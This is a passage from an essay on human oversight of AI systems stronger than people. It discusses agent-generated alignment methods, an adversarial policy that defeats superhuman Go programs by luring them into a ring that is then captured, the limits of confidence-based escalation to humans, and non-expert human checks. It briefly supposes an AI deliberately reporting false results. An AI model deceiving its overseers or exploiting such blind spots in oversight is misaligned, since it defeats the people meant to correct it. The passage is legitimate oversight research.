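A model rated the human ideas as slightly less novel than the agents' winning methods, even though the agents tended to converge. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic technique. On a 100-point novelty scale, the human ideas scored 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power-seeking, while the agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42. When the researchers told the agents to submit only novel methods, the agents' scores rose to 64 and 66. Ratings by a model on two topics are weak evidence, and a model may fail to recognize what is unusual about a human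 idea. Still, the ratings give no sign that people were exploring ideas the agents couldn't reach.

In both groups of runs, the agents had also read the human literature before they began. As Chen and colleagues point out, the experiment therefore tests whether a new suggestion from one person helps an agent that already has hundreds of older suggestions from other people, rather than whether human ideas help.

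People had also decided what counted as a failure and which benchmarks measured it. The agents can only improve scores on existing benchmarks, so they can't address new or rare failures until someone notices them. Chen and colleagues expect people to keep choosing or building the benchmarks, much as the librarian sets the question in a debate. This work also takes skill, and they propose automating some of it, for example with a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test.

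### A weakness that several Go programs shared

The best evidence that people can beat a system far stronger than themselves comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them completely. Go programs have been better than the best human players for years.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. This adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and could check how KataGo would respond to any position. With about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Human amateurs could still beat the adversary easily. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring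 of stones and then capturing the ring.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. A rule that routes decisions to a person when the model's confidence is low would never have done so here.

One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, is a Go expert. He studied the adversary's games, learned the trick and used it without help from a computer. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that he exploited the weakness in 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero, another program. Other people have since repeated the attack on several more programs.

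The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning about 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against a third program, ELF OpenGo. The conditions differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Pelrine's. But he seems to have understood a general idea that the adversary had learned only as a way to beat KataGo.

The weakness is a shared blind spot on a larger scale, since it affects separately developed programs as well as copies of one. *Vision transformer*, another page on the site, lists six programs that have it and argues that it probably has a common cause in all of them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ruled out the type of neural network as the cause by training a program with a different type, which had the same weakness. They suspect self-play is the cause. A program that only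 plays an opponent with its own strength and way of choosing moves may never explore the positions in which both would go wrong. Debate training also pits copies of a model against each other.

Tseng and colleagues also tried to repair the weakness with more training. KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defended program, still won 81 percent of its games against it. The latest official KataGo network they tested, from May 2024, lost more than half its games to another new adversary. People can learn to defend against these attacks in minutes, because the variations that defeat the program look much the same to a human.

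This supports the suggestion that a system which learns mainly from itself can keep mistakes that people would notice. But people hadn't noticed this one until an adversarial program searching for weaknesses found it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a partner and adviser since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before then. People recognized the error as soon as they saw it, and they understood it better than the program that had found it.

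A developer could take this as a reason to fund a separately trained adversary before paying for human participants, but the adversary learned from thousands of games with a clear winner. In a debate about library hours, there is no rule for determining that the winning argument was wrong, so a person would have to recognize the error there too, even if a machine had produced the example.

### Errors that are rare but expensive

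Every error counts equally in an opportunity of 1.8 percent, regardless of the harm it does. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and 49 of these do one unit of harm each while the other does 1,000. Correcting the most harmful answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and removes 95 percent of the harm.

Shared errors are more likely to do serious harm, because they happen everywhere at once. A librarian who forgets when the last bus leaves misleads one town, but if every copy of a model assumes that buses run until ten, every town that consults it may keep its library open too late for people to get home.

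Errors can also become more frequent when someone looks for them. The ring of stones rarely mattered in ordinary games of Go, but the adversary produced it repeatedly. A trained debater might similarly steer towards questions that people get wrong.

None of this helps if the human's mistakes are as harmful as the model's. In the first calculation, a person who checked 1,000 answers from the better model would correct 18 errors and wrongly reject about 225 good answers. But if her objection only delays the decision until someone has looked into it, a mistaken objection only wastes time. A developer could accept a dozen such delays for each real error caught if the decision were important enough, but hardly any would for routine questions.

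### What a person can supply without special skill

The second calculation describes a human who is worse than the model by the same amount on every question, but for real people the gap varies by question. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the librarian does much worse than the model overall but better on questions that depend on local facts.

| Questions | Number | Model right | Librarian right |
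|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on local facts | 100 | 70 | 95 |
| Others | 900 | 880 | 600 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 695 |

Using her answers to the first 100 questions and the model's answers to the rest gives 975 right answers, which halves the number of errors. Improving the model's reasoning wouldn't necessarily reduce her contribution, because the model may lack information rather than skill. But someone has to know which questions she should answer, and attempts to choose between people and models by reading the question have had mixed results so far.

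A more capable model might work out some of what the librarian knows from the data it already has. It might notice that two versions of a timetable conflict, or infer from complaints on a local website that the last bus now leaves earlier. But if the driver announced the change this morning and nobody has written it down, the model has nothing to infer it from. A live feed from the bus company would supply the fact without any human. The librarian's advantage on local facts therefore lasts as long as she has access to information that the model doesn't, and developers have good reasons to extend the model's access.

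Physical checks are similar. She can count the empty seats on a Saturday or try the door of the proposed reading room, though a camera or sensor could do some of this more cheaply. There is still a safety reason to send a person. If everything she knows about the room comes through the model, her agreement with it confirms very little. Someone who goes to look makes an observation that the model didn't select or describe, and needs no special ability to see that a door is locked. An independent observation would matter most with a system that might report false results on purpose.

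Reporting her own wishes also takes little skill, and her answer carries an authority that even a perfect prediction of it wouldn't. A developer could separately measure how much information her answer adds by recording the model's prediction before asking her, then asking her again a few weeks later. If the prediction matches her first answer as often as her second answer does, asking her has given the developer very little information beyond the model's prediction. The same check works for local facts, with the true timetable in place of her second answer. The developer would have to repeat it as the model improves and the town changes.

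Even these contributions depend on some understanding of the problem. However capable the model becomes, the librarian still knows when the last bus leaves, but she will mention it only if she can see that the plan relies on a bus. She could miss that in a plan with hundreds of steps. The model could list the local facts that its plan depends on for her to check. Checking them would take almost no skill, but the list would again omit anything that no copy of the model had thought of.
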